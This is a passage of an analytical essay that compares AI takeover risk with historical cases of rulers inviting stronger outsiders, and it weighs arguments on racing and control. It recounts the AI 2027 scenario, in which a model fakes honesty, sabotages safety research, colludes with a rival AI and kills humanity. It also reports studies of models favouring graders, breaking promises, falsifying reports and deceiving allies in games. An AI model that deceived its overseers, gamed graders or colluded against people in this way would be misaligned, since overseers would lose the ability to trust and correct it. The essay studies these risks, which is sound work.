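Six years earlier, Kokotajlo had questioned the assumption that an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He pointed to three men who conquered far larger powers within a few years of one another. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took its emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, although his enemies sometimes had more cannon.

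Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of Cortés's success. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better. He suggests that the Europeans were also more cunning because they had done this kind of thing before, and that they knew which promises they could break and how to persuade local people to join them. By his figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies at the final assault on Tenochtitlan.

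An AI might therefore only need to be as far ahead of people as the conquistadors were ahead of their opponents. It would not need miraculous weapons or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Kokotajlo pictured a war between two groups of humans, one of which had AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and robots. The side with the advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are "de facto rulers" and use the humans who obey them to put down those who don't. Pizarro and his successors ruled Peru in a similar way, through puppets such as Manco Inca.

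Kokotajlo warned that he was no historian and had not studied the cases in detail, and that they prove nothing about AI. His summary of the Mexican war also misdates Cortés's alliance with Tlaxcala, which began in 1519, not after the retreat from Tenochtitlan in 1520. It describes the city as thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, though Tlaxcala was independent. These errors matter here because Tlaxcala's leaders were choosing in 1520 to keep an ally they already knew.

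Several readers objected that disease, above all smallpox, was mostly responsible for the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. In the Americas, he argued, it helped the Spaniards by weakening and disrupting their enemies, but an empire that lost nine-tenths of its strength would still have been far stronger than Pizarro's 168 men. The critics answered that a society that lost nine-tenths of its people would lose much more than nine-tenths of its power, because it could no longer organise itself. Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew that limit after reading three history books.

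Tlaxcala allied with Cortés in 1519 and smallpox arrived in 1520, so disease cannot explain why the Tlaxcalans let him in. It does help explain why they couldn't get him out, since smallpox killed one of their main leaders and later epidemics depopulated the province. If AI followed the same course, people might welcome it without a crisis, but it might need a crisis to take over.

In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo also asked why the Tlaxcalans did not fear being next, since Spaniards frightening enough to be useful allies should also have looked like dangerous enemies. He left the question open. One reader suggested that each side was exploiting the other and that the Tlaxcalans lost the struggle that followed the victory.

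Some Tlaxcalans, such as the younger Xicotencatl, were afraid of the Spaniards. The others could see how strong the Spaniards were but seem to have expected them to rule as Mexican cities did. People who know AI as software that does a job and then stops could make a similar mistake about strong AI.

### The five premises

Neither Harari nor Kokotajlo sets the argument out in steps. For strong AI to be an outsider like the Ottomans or the Mongols, five things have to be true:

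- strong AI acts on ends, meaning that it works to bring about some results and avoid others;
- it is, or will be, abler than the people who use it;
- rivalry makes each side hand over more to it than they otherwise would;
- what they hand over is hard to take back;
- its ends may diverge from theirs.

The historical cases support the premise about rivalry more than any other. The historical counterpart is letting the outsider's army in. During the Byzantine civil war, the regency reportedly let Orhan's soldiers sell captured Byzantine subjects, a concession no government would have considered in peacetime. But the Song made both of their alliances without competing with anyone for the outsider's support, so rivalry is not the only reason for taking such a risk.

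Orhan could fight for only one side at a time, but two rival states can both use AI, and two rival firms can even use the same model. Each rival may then gain little advantage over the other while both become more dependent on AI.

Three features of the old cases bear on whether people could take back what they had handed over. First, the outsider gained a foothold. Ottoman soldiers stayed in Tzympe after the campaign that brought them there, and an AI system might similarly keep its access to a company's servers or an army's networks after its original task ended. Second, the host came to depend on the outsider. Kantakouzenos won his war in 1347 but kept calling on Orhan because he could not afford his own army. An organisation would depend on AI in a similar way if its staff had left or forgotten how to do the work. Third, the rival was removed. Once the Jin were gone, nobody stood between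 the Song and the Mongols, and a state that used AI to defeat every competitor would have nobody left to help it against the AI.

These cases only partly support the premise, because some inviters did get rid of the outsider. Tang China withdrew from Korea and the French army sailed home from America, but both had wars to fight elsewhere. These precedents may offer little reassurance about AI, because an AI system can run as many copies of itself as the available computers allow, so a crisis in one place need not draw it away from another.

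The premise about ability is harder to judge from history. Cortés's success shows that the outsider does not have to be stronger at the start, but whether AI will surpass its users is a question about technology. If it does, they will be worse off than Kantakouzenos in one way. Orhan had better soldiers, but Kantakouzenos could understand what Orhan was doing, while users of an AI that is better at strategy than they are might not notice that they are losing.

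The historical cases cannot support the two premises about ends. Nobody had to prove that Orhan had ends of his own, or that they differed from Kantakouzenos's. With AI, both claims are in dispute, and only tests on AI systems can settle them. An AI with dangerous ends would also have acquired them from training that its makers designed, whereas the Ottomans' ambitions did not come from Kantakouzenos.

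A takeover does not require the premise about rivalry, because a company might hand over just as much for profit, but the other four premises must all be true. If each is 80% likely, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 95% each it is 81%, and at 50% each it is 6%. So someone who finds every premise fairly plausible may still reasonably doubt the conclusion. Even if all four are true, the AI would only have a motive and an opportunity, and it might still fail or never try.

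### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and four co-authors turned the argument into a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In it, the leading American company, OpenBrain, races its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The scenario has two endings, and in the one where the race continues, the AI takes over.

In September 2027 OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. About 300,000 copies run at 50 times human speed and make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it to succeed at difficult tasks but could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so it learned to appear honest in the rest. Its goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain already trusts it to run the company's cybersecurity and is about to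 let it design its own successor.

The company's researchers find that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its intelligence to sabotage the work. They also examine its internal processes and find evidence that it thinks about deception and AI takeover surprisingly often. Both results could have innocent explanations. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to an older model, but DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem.

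Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's ends instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 advises most senior officials, who would find losing it as disabling as losing both their laptop and their best friend. China, now three months behind and alarmed by its own researchers' evidence of misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning.

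In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case to Beijing about America. Both countries put their AIs in charge of arms production and take humans out of military decisions. The next year the AIs propose a peace settlement, under which a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 will replace them both. Each government believes that Consensus-1 will look after its country, but the AIs have designed it to serve themselves. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

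The story contains all five premises, and some of its scenes are close to the old cases. China's offer recalls the last Jin emperor's appeal to the Song, another warning from a losing rival that had obvious reasons to exaggerate. The story ends differently from the historical cases, in which one outsider defeated or outlasted the others. Here each side has its own outsider, and the two make a deal against both inviters. It is as if Shirkuh and Amalric had agreed to divide Egypt instead of fighting over it, in which case Shawar's method of setting one against the other would have failed much sooner. Kokotajlo had already written in 2020 that he expected AIs to be good at coordinating, even while competing fiercely.

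A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent without showing that it is likely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their account of what happens inside the AIs best-guess speculation, and they explored many other branches. The story also depends on some close decisions. If two committee members had changed their votes, OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4, as it does in the other ending.

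It also assumes that one American company is well ahead of the others. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind. A company in that position would have even less time to investigate a warning before it lost its lead.

### Reliance on AI by late 2026

The US military already depends on AI to choose targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Maven, the software the military used in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and proposes aircraft or weapons to attack them. A human user then orders the strike. Maven helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as the military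 could have managed before.

Claude supplied Maven's language abilities. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them and gave their coordinates. It also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess whether a strike would be legal. By 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets struck. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports critics' claims that relying too heavily on AI had led to targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths.

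A military that relied on AI targeting software would find it hard to go back. CSIS cites an assessment from an earlier series of exercises, in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Without the software, the military would have to find and train about a hundred times as many people, or accept being slower.

The Pentagon faced a version of this problem when it fell out with Anthropic. After the company refused to drop terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. But Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* reported in the first days of the war with Iran that the military was still using Claude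 there because it was so central to targeting. A senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, later admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on another model in its classified systems.

This is good evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show an AI pursuing ends of its own. Anthropic's managers decided to refuse, and Claude had no part in it. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers, since OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to provide models for its classified networks. Having several suppliers protects it against any one of them, but leaves it just as dependent on AI. The United States also wasn't desperate when it turned to Maven. It was much stronger than Iran and wanted to strike faster, so its motive was closer to Machiavelli's "ambition" than to his "fear".

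AI companies are also handing part of the work of building AI to their models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic's models produced the ratings behind this figure, so the estimate partly depends on the systems it is meant to measure.

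KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, adds that Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the research but did not work fully autonomously on any of it. About 30,000 AI agents worked on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. It made more than a billion such decisions that month, so it must have blocked over 21,000 actions. Many of these may have been harmless errors. Nobody could check a billion decisions by hand, so the screening has to be largely automatic.

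*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly through the help it gives researchers. These estimates are rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

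METR's figures give a rough idea of how far Anthropic would fall behind if it stopped using AI in its research. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would fall from 2 to about 1.2 times the old rate, a cut of 40%. After a year, Anthropic would be almost five months behind a rival that had started level and kept using AI. With METR's lower figure the gap would be about two months, the same as the lead that OpenBrain's committee was afraid to lose.

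## The case that the comparison misleads, and what tests of AI systems show

The Ottomans already had land, a ruler and an army when Kantakouzenos asked them for help, whereas an AI system has none of these. A company designs it, trains it and decides what it can reach, and it runs on machines that somebody else owns. Critics can therefore argue that the comparison fails because the inviter has built its helper instead of letting in a stranger.

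### A helper without a country

An outsider is weaker without a homeland. The Jurchens left Kaifeng in the spring of 1126, withdrew beyond the reach of the Song army, and came back that winter to take the city. A misaligned AI would have to find its computers, money and human helpers inside the inviter's own domain, and an owner who noticed in time could shut it down.

But soldiers with no country behind them have also taken power. Saladin's successors in Egypt bought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea and trained them as slave soldiers, known as Mamluks. Sultan al-Salih bought a great many, because his Mamluks had stood by him when other troops deserted. He died in 1249, and the next year they murdered his heir and took over. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. Their revolt shows that owning and training soldiers doesn't guarantee their obedience. It is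 arguably closer to AI than anything Kantakouzenos did, although it isn't a case of inviting an outsider, because no foreign ruler had sent the Mamluks.

Another difference is that both rivals can have AI at once. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that hostile states can match the most advanced AI within months, because it has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. If each side has its own systems, trained by different people for different purposes, AI may never act as a single party, just as cavalry never did.

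This weakens the comparison to one outsider conquering both rivals. It does less to protect each inviter from its own AI, since the Almoravids deposed the king of Seville, who had invited them, without coordinating with another outside power. Two competing AIs might also be easier to play off against each other, unless they gained more by cooperating.

### AI as a tool

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AI should count as a party. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and describes it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but they reject treating it like a separate species or as an agent that determines its own future.

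Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on distinguishing capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They would concentrate on keeping power away from very capable AI, whereas people who fear a takeover tend to assume it will get power whatever anyone does, and so concentrate on giving it the right aims. Most of their methods come from older kinds of engineering. A system gets access only to what its task requires, automatic cut-offs stop it at set limits, and designers make important actions reversible. Simpler, more reliable AI can also monitor more capable AI. They have little faith in making a person approve every action, because that person either starts approving everything without checking or loses out to a less careful competitor.

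Applied to the historical cases, this advice means not giving the outsider a foothold. A ruler who followed it might hire Turkish soldiers but would not quarter them in Tzympe. The advice is sensible whether or not AI has goals of its own. In a later guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that controlling AI without aligning it is possible, needs no scientific breakthrough, and doesn't even seem particularly hard.

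They are confident partly because they expect the market to make companies keep AI under control, since badly controlled systems will make too many mistakes to be worth using. This is plausible for mistakes that people can see. A more worrying system would do excellent work until it was in a position to do something else. Similarly, Kantakouzenos kept calling on Orhan's soldiers because they won battles.

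Narayanan and Kapoor also regard races to cut corners on safety as an old and curable problem. American meatpackers and steamboat owners ran such races while other people suffered the harm from accidents, and regulation made the owners bear the consequences. They think the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because Cruise lost its licence. The Byzantine factions also harmed other people when their allies enslaved the villagers of Thrace, but no regulator had authority over the factions, just as none has authority over two rival states today. The essay explicitly excludes military AI, where the historical comparison is strongest.

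In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that AI is not just another tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. The disagreement is partly about words. A chess program has no wishes, but it makes sense to play against it as if it were trying to win. Calling AI a tool doesn't settle the matter, because a tool could still work steadily towards a result that its users didn't want.

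### The supplier as the outsider

For a country that buys its AI abroad, the supplier is already an outsider in the ordinary sense. An American or Chinese AI company has a homeland, a government with an army, and its own interests.

Harari made this point at Davos when he warned about AI immigrants with foreign loyalties. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he said the United States encourages other countries to close their borders to human immigrants but open them very wide to American AI. He also asked what a country would do if it refused to recognise AIs as legal persons and the United States recognised millions of them. The country could let companies run by American AIs do business on its territory, or block them and cut itself off from the American financial system, which would be very expensive for a small country.

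The supplier version easily meets the first two conditions for the pattern, because the customer asks for help and the supplier is often stronger. It is less clear what would count as losing land or power. Without invading, a supplier could raise prices, collect the customer's secrets, or withdraw the service at a bad moment. The withdrawal would resemble what happened in 1349, when Ottoman troops crossed the Hebros to help Kantakouzenos and then turned back. Even the Pentagon could not easily replace a single AI supplier in 2026, and most governments have far less bargaining power.

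On the other hand, a customer can protect itself against a supplier by ordinary means. It can buy from two competing suppliers, as Shawar did with armies, which worked for about four years. It can also run a model on its own computers if the maker has released the files. Nobody abroad can then switch the model off, though it still contains whatever the maker trained into it.

A government can best protect itself against a foreign AI supplier by owning the computers and the model, but this may do nothing to protect it against misaligned AI. If the model itself were misaligned, the government would be running it on its own computers.

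### What Rome kept in Roman hands

Rome relied on outsiders for much of its intellectual work and stayed in charge. *The Gradual Disempowerment of the Roman Empire* (Gupta, 2026) uses this as a model of how to hand work to AI. Greeks served the Romans as doctors, tutors, secretaries, accountants, librarians and architects. Traditionalists such as Cato the Elder objected to Greek doctors, but the army needed medicine that worked, and in 46 BC Caesar offered Greek physicians citizenship.

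Gupta thinks the arrangement served Rome well because Latins kept control of the law, the army, the magistracies and the Senate. When individual Greeks became too powerful, the Romans got rid of them. The freedmen Narcissus and Pallas gained great influence and wealth as administrators under the emperor Claudius, and both were later put to death. Later emperors gave such posts to Romans of the equestrian class, who had careers and reputations to protect.

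The Latin West later forgot Greek and lost contact with the Greek-speaking East, so it could no longer read the books on which its medicine, astronomy and philosophy depended. Scribes skipped Greek passages and wrote that they were Greek and could not be read. Gupta concludes that handing over intellectual work is fine as long as the people who do so can still read it and redo it themselves. He expects AI agents to communicate increasingly through protocols and formal languages that no human understands natively.

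Gupta is concerned here with AI that does what people want so well that they give up their skills, then their decisions. This is a different danger from a mutiny, because Rome could become dependent on its Greek doctors and secretaries even if they didn't want power.

Rome was also in a much stronger position than those who invited in a stronger outsider. It had conquered Greece before it came to depend on Greeks, and an emperor's freedman had no army to call on. No rival was pressing Rome to hand over more than it wanted to. Rome did less well when it relied on outsiders as soldiers. By the fifth century the western empire depended heavily on Germanic troops under Germanic commanders, and in 476 one of those commanders, Odoacer, deposed the last emperor in Italy.

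By Gupta's standard, modern governments have kept the right to decide but given away much of the work behind a decision. With Maven, a person still orders each strike, but the software does much of the work before the order. On the first day of the war with Iran, the United States hit over 40 targets an hour. How much thought each target received depends on how many officers shared the work of approving them. If each officer had only a minute or two per target, their approval would be close to the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

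People have kept more control over the law, since AI systems still cannot own property or sue in their own name. Supervision is more mixed, because people at Anthropic oversee the research that Claude leads, but automatic screening has to judge most of what its agents do. Rome never had to rely on Greeks to watch other Greeks on that scale.

### Whose wishes a model follows

A developer can examine an AI in ways that no Song envoy could examine the Mongols. The developer can run the same system thousands of times, change what it has learned and see how its behavior differs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to find out whether OpenAI's models follow their developers' wishes or something else.

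In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do the task well. It may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and deliver that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that has learned to do the task well.

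To separate them, the researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure of reward-seeking is

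R(grader wants it, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants it, grader doesn't).

A positive result means the grader's wishes influenced the model more than users' wishes did. The conflict between them matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume users wanted the same thing. The researchers used documents rather than telling the model directly what the grader wanted, because a capable model can recognise such a statement as a test and answer accordingly.

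They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the others instead, the results changed much less from version to version. So the training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general.

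In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the preferences were reversed. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second honesty test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

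Training a model to cheat made the tendency stronger. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, on coding tasks until it learned to tamper with the tests that scored it. The average gap in favour of the grader, measured on coding style, was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. Similar training raised the gap from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

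This is direct evidence that a model's goals can differ from those of its makers, and that training itself can cause the difference. Owning and training the AI is therefore weaker protection than it sounds. However, the o3 results come from a single run and from versions without the safety training that a released product would get. Most of the tasks were short and simple. The documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although that would not easily explain why the effect grew during training.

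The method also gave a partly wrong result in one of its checks. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the measure could identify whom each model was trained to please. It mostly could, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is reasonable, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

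A reward-seeking model resembles Machiavelli's mercenary more than his auxiliary. It works for the score, as a mercenary works for pay, and doesn't need to serve another master. Some reward-seekers would be closer to auxiliaries because they might want the score only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to their aims. The test can't distinguish between the two kinds. It shows a model breaking a promise to satisfy a grader, which is very different from planning to take over a company.

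Retraining is also less of an advantage if the model learns the wrong lesson. Penalising a reward-seeking model for lying may teach it that graders now check for lies, without changing how it acts when it expects nobody to check. Monitoring the model's internal activity can help catch this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such a monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model had written nothing about grading. The Song had no such tool, but a developer still has to know what the signs mean and be willing to act on them.

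### Games of alliance and betrayal

Researchers have also watched AI systems make and break alliances in games. In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate privately, then all reveal their moves at once, and they may break their agreements. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that people long thought the game was too hard for AI, because winning depends on dealing with other players as much as on tactics.

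In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against people in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Its designers tried to keep it honest by making its messages match its planned moves. But Cicero could change its plans after sending a message, so it could break a promise that had matched its plans a few minutes earlier. Fearon's commitment problem is much the same, since it doesn't require anyone to lie.

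Cicero needed special training to play Diplomacy, but by 2025 ordinary language models could play it without any. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) checked whether four of these models kept their promises when playing as France in eight games each. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The models broke 10–30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 60–78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units.

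These figures probably overstate how often the models meant to betray anyone. Another AI model determined what qualified as a promise, and it treated a failure to act as a breach. In separate tests, models gave invalid orders 6–14% of the time, so some broken promises may have been mistakes. A promise to stay neutral is also easier to keep than a promise to coordinate an attack.

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how the models played, so a model that plays like Cortés may be doing so because it was told to. Duffy and colleagues found that Mistral Small, a small model, left its units standing still in 58.9% of its orders. More aggressive instructions, including the line "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards", reduced this to 24.1%. Devstral, another small model, won nine games out of ten with these instructions, up from three.

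A test's scoring can also affect whether models make peace. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a war game in which two language models accepted only 3 of 46 ceasefire offers and 1 of 14 peace offers. However, a win was worth three points and a peace only one, so a model that expected to win had good reason to refuse. But the rules don't explain everything. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes repeated games in which OpenAI's models often went back to cooperating even after a betrayal had worked. Gemini's models tested their partners with betrayals, which lost them trust in longer games.

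The game So Long Sucker comes closest to the historical pattern, because a player needs allies to survive but only one player can win. Four game theorists, including John Nash, devised it in 1950, according to *So Long Sucker* (2024), a mathematical study of the game. Four players start with chips of different colours, and the last player left wins. In January 2026 a developer had Gemini 3 Flash play it against three other models. The first report, also titled *So Long Sucker*, says Gemini won 90% of the longer games, while a later one, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, says 70%.

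Gemini often won by offering to hold other players' chips in what it called an "alliance bank", promising to return them, and then declaring the bank closed. The models could also write private notes, and the developer found 107 cases in which a model's notes contradicted what it told the other players. In one, Gemini planned to ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, while publicly proposing to work with Yellow. This is better evidence of deliberate deception than a broken promise in Diplomacy, because the notes record the intention. However, Gemini's opponents were weak. A reader who tried the game reported that Kimi K2 kept losing track of who held which chips.

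When four copies of Gemini played each other in 16 games, the bank no longer appeared and they talked about taking fair turns instead. Each copy won about a quarter of the games, but identical players would do that on average however they behaved. The change in what they said does suggest that a model could behave well with its equals and exploit weaker players.

People did much better than the AI opponents had. The developer put the game online, and people won 88.4% of 605 completed games against three AIs, compared with 25% by chance. Only about one session in ten was completed, so the win rate may overstate how well people played. The AIs directed 86% of their eliminations at one another, compared with 67% if they had chosen at random, since two of each AI's three opponents were AIs. People could let them fight and then deal with the survivor. Three copies of Kimi K2 did no better than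 mixed teams, and lost to the human 92.8% of the time.

These results support the objection that AIs may not act as one party, at least for the models of early 2026, but they are weak evidence about stronger systems. Nobody had told the AIs to cooperate against the human, and each could win only if the other two lost. Two AIs that could divide the gains, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do, would have more reason to cooperate.

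A game that rewards betrayal can show that a model is able to deceive an ally, plan several moves ahead and choose a good moment to turn, but not that it would do the same to its owner. The people who beat the AIs at So Long Sucker also betrayed their allies, which isn't evidence that they would steal from their employers. Players of the game have agreed to risk being deceived, unlike someone who gives an AI access to a bank account. Good behaviour in a game would be just as hard to interpret, since a model might keep its promises only because the rules rewarded honesty. In a more useful test, researchers would tell the model to protect its human partner, then give it a chance to gain by breaking its word when it had reason to think that nobody would find out.

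## The case for using strong AI before a rival does, and whether rivals can hold back together

A government can accept that strong AI might escape its control and still want to build it quickly. If its rival will build it anyway, holding back only changes who gets it first, and defeat by that rival may seem the more immediate danger. Kantakouzenos and the Byzantine regency could each have argued this way about Orhan's army in 1346.

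### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost everything, to decide the military balance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." If he is right, a democracy that stops work out of caution will be defenseless against whoever continues.

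Aschenbrenner also argued that safety was a reason to hurry, because a country two years ahead of its rivals could stop for some months to fix a dangerous system, which would be impossible with a lead of only two months. He doubted that a treaty would help, because a signatory that suddenly sped up its work could win before the others caught up. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended acquiring human-level AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

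Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but one of their examples shows why a sensible government might choose it. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. It therefore sees a 10% risk of disaster if it builds and a 20% risk if it waits. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, even though the 10% risk falls on everyone alive.

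Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts part of this argument while asking for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". President Trump set a looser version of the same condition. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

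David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has two other objections, neither of which depends on China. In September he told CBS News that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. But someone who thinks the danger of losing control is exaggerated will favour racing even if they fear a rival only a little.

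The argument for racing is convincing only if the rival would go ahead anyway. The Byzantine regency did bid for Turkish troops, but there is no comparable evidence of what China would do if the United States stopped, because the United States has never stopped.

### Whether a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman ask what else follows from two beliefs that a supporter of racing needs: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. They do not try to settle how dangerous superintelligence is.

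AI would give a state a decisive advantage only if it improved too suddenly for other states to catch up and could also stop a nuclear power from retaliating. A Chinese or Russian government that expected this would have good reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, and the attempt to build superintelligence would then have led to war.

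Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry. It might hide the project, but the electricity use, supply chains and researchers would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Spying makes the problem worse, because if China can steal the American models, the United States gains no lasting lead, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

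If the same two beliefs are true, losing control would be both worse and more likely. An AI system that could defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its owner if it went wrong. The sudden improvement that made it decisive would leave researchers little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Competition would also draw people and computers away from that work. Even if the system obeyed, the few people commanding it could overthrow their own government. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win so that liberal democracy would survive, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that it would survive an American victory.

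This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who held both beliefs. It is weaker against people who expect AI to strengthen armies gradually, although Katzke and Futerman point out that such people have no reason to race for superintelligence in particular. A more serious gap is that a government could understand the military value of superintelligence and still dismiss the danger of losing control. It would then race, even if a better-informed government would hold back.

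Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

### How sure each side must be of the other

Whether they are right depends on how large the dangers are. Let *a* be what a state gains by holding back instead of racing when its rival also holds back. Let *b* be what it loses by holding back when its rival races. If both are positive, the state should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than

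b / (a + b).

If *a* is negative, no amount of trust is enough, and the state is in a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with made-up scores. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. Here *a* is 8 and *b* is 1, so holding back is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11% sure its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

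The example with a 10% risk gives a very different answer. If both states hold back, the United States avoids disaster, and if it builds alone, it avoids disaster 90% of the time, so *a* is 0.1. If China is also building and the United States can still finish first, *b* is 0.9. The United States would have to be 90% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself, which would require very good inspections.

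The risk of war narrows this difference. Suppose that building superintelligence also carried a 15% chance of a ruinous war. The total risk of building it would rise from 10% to 23.5%, and the United States would do better to hold back even if there were a 20% chance that China would go ahead.

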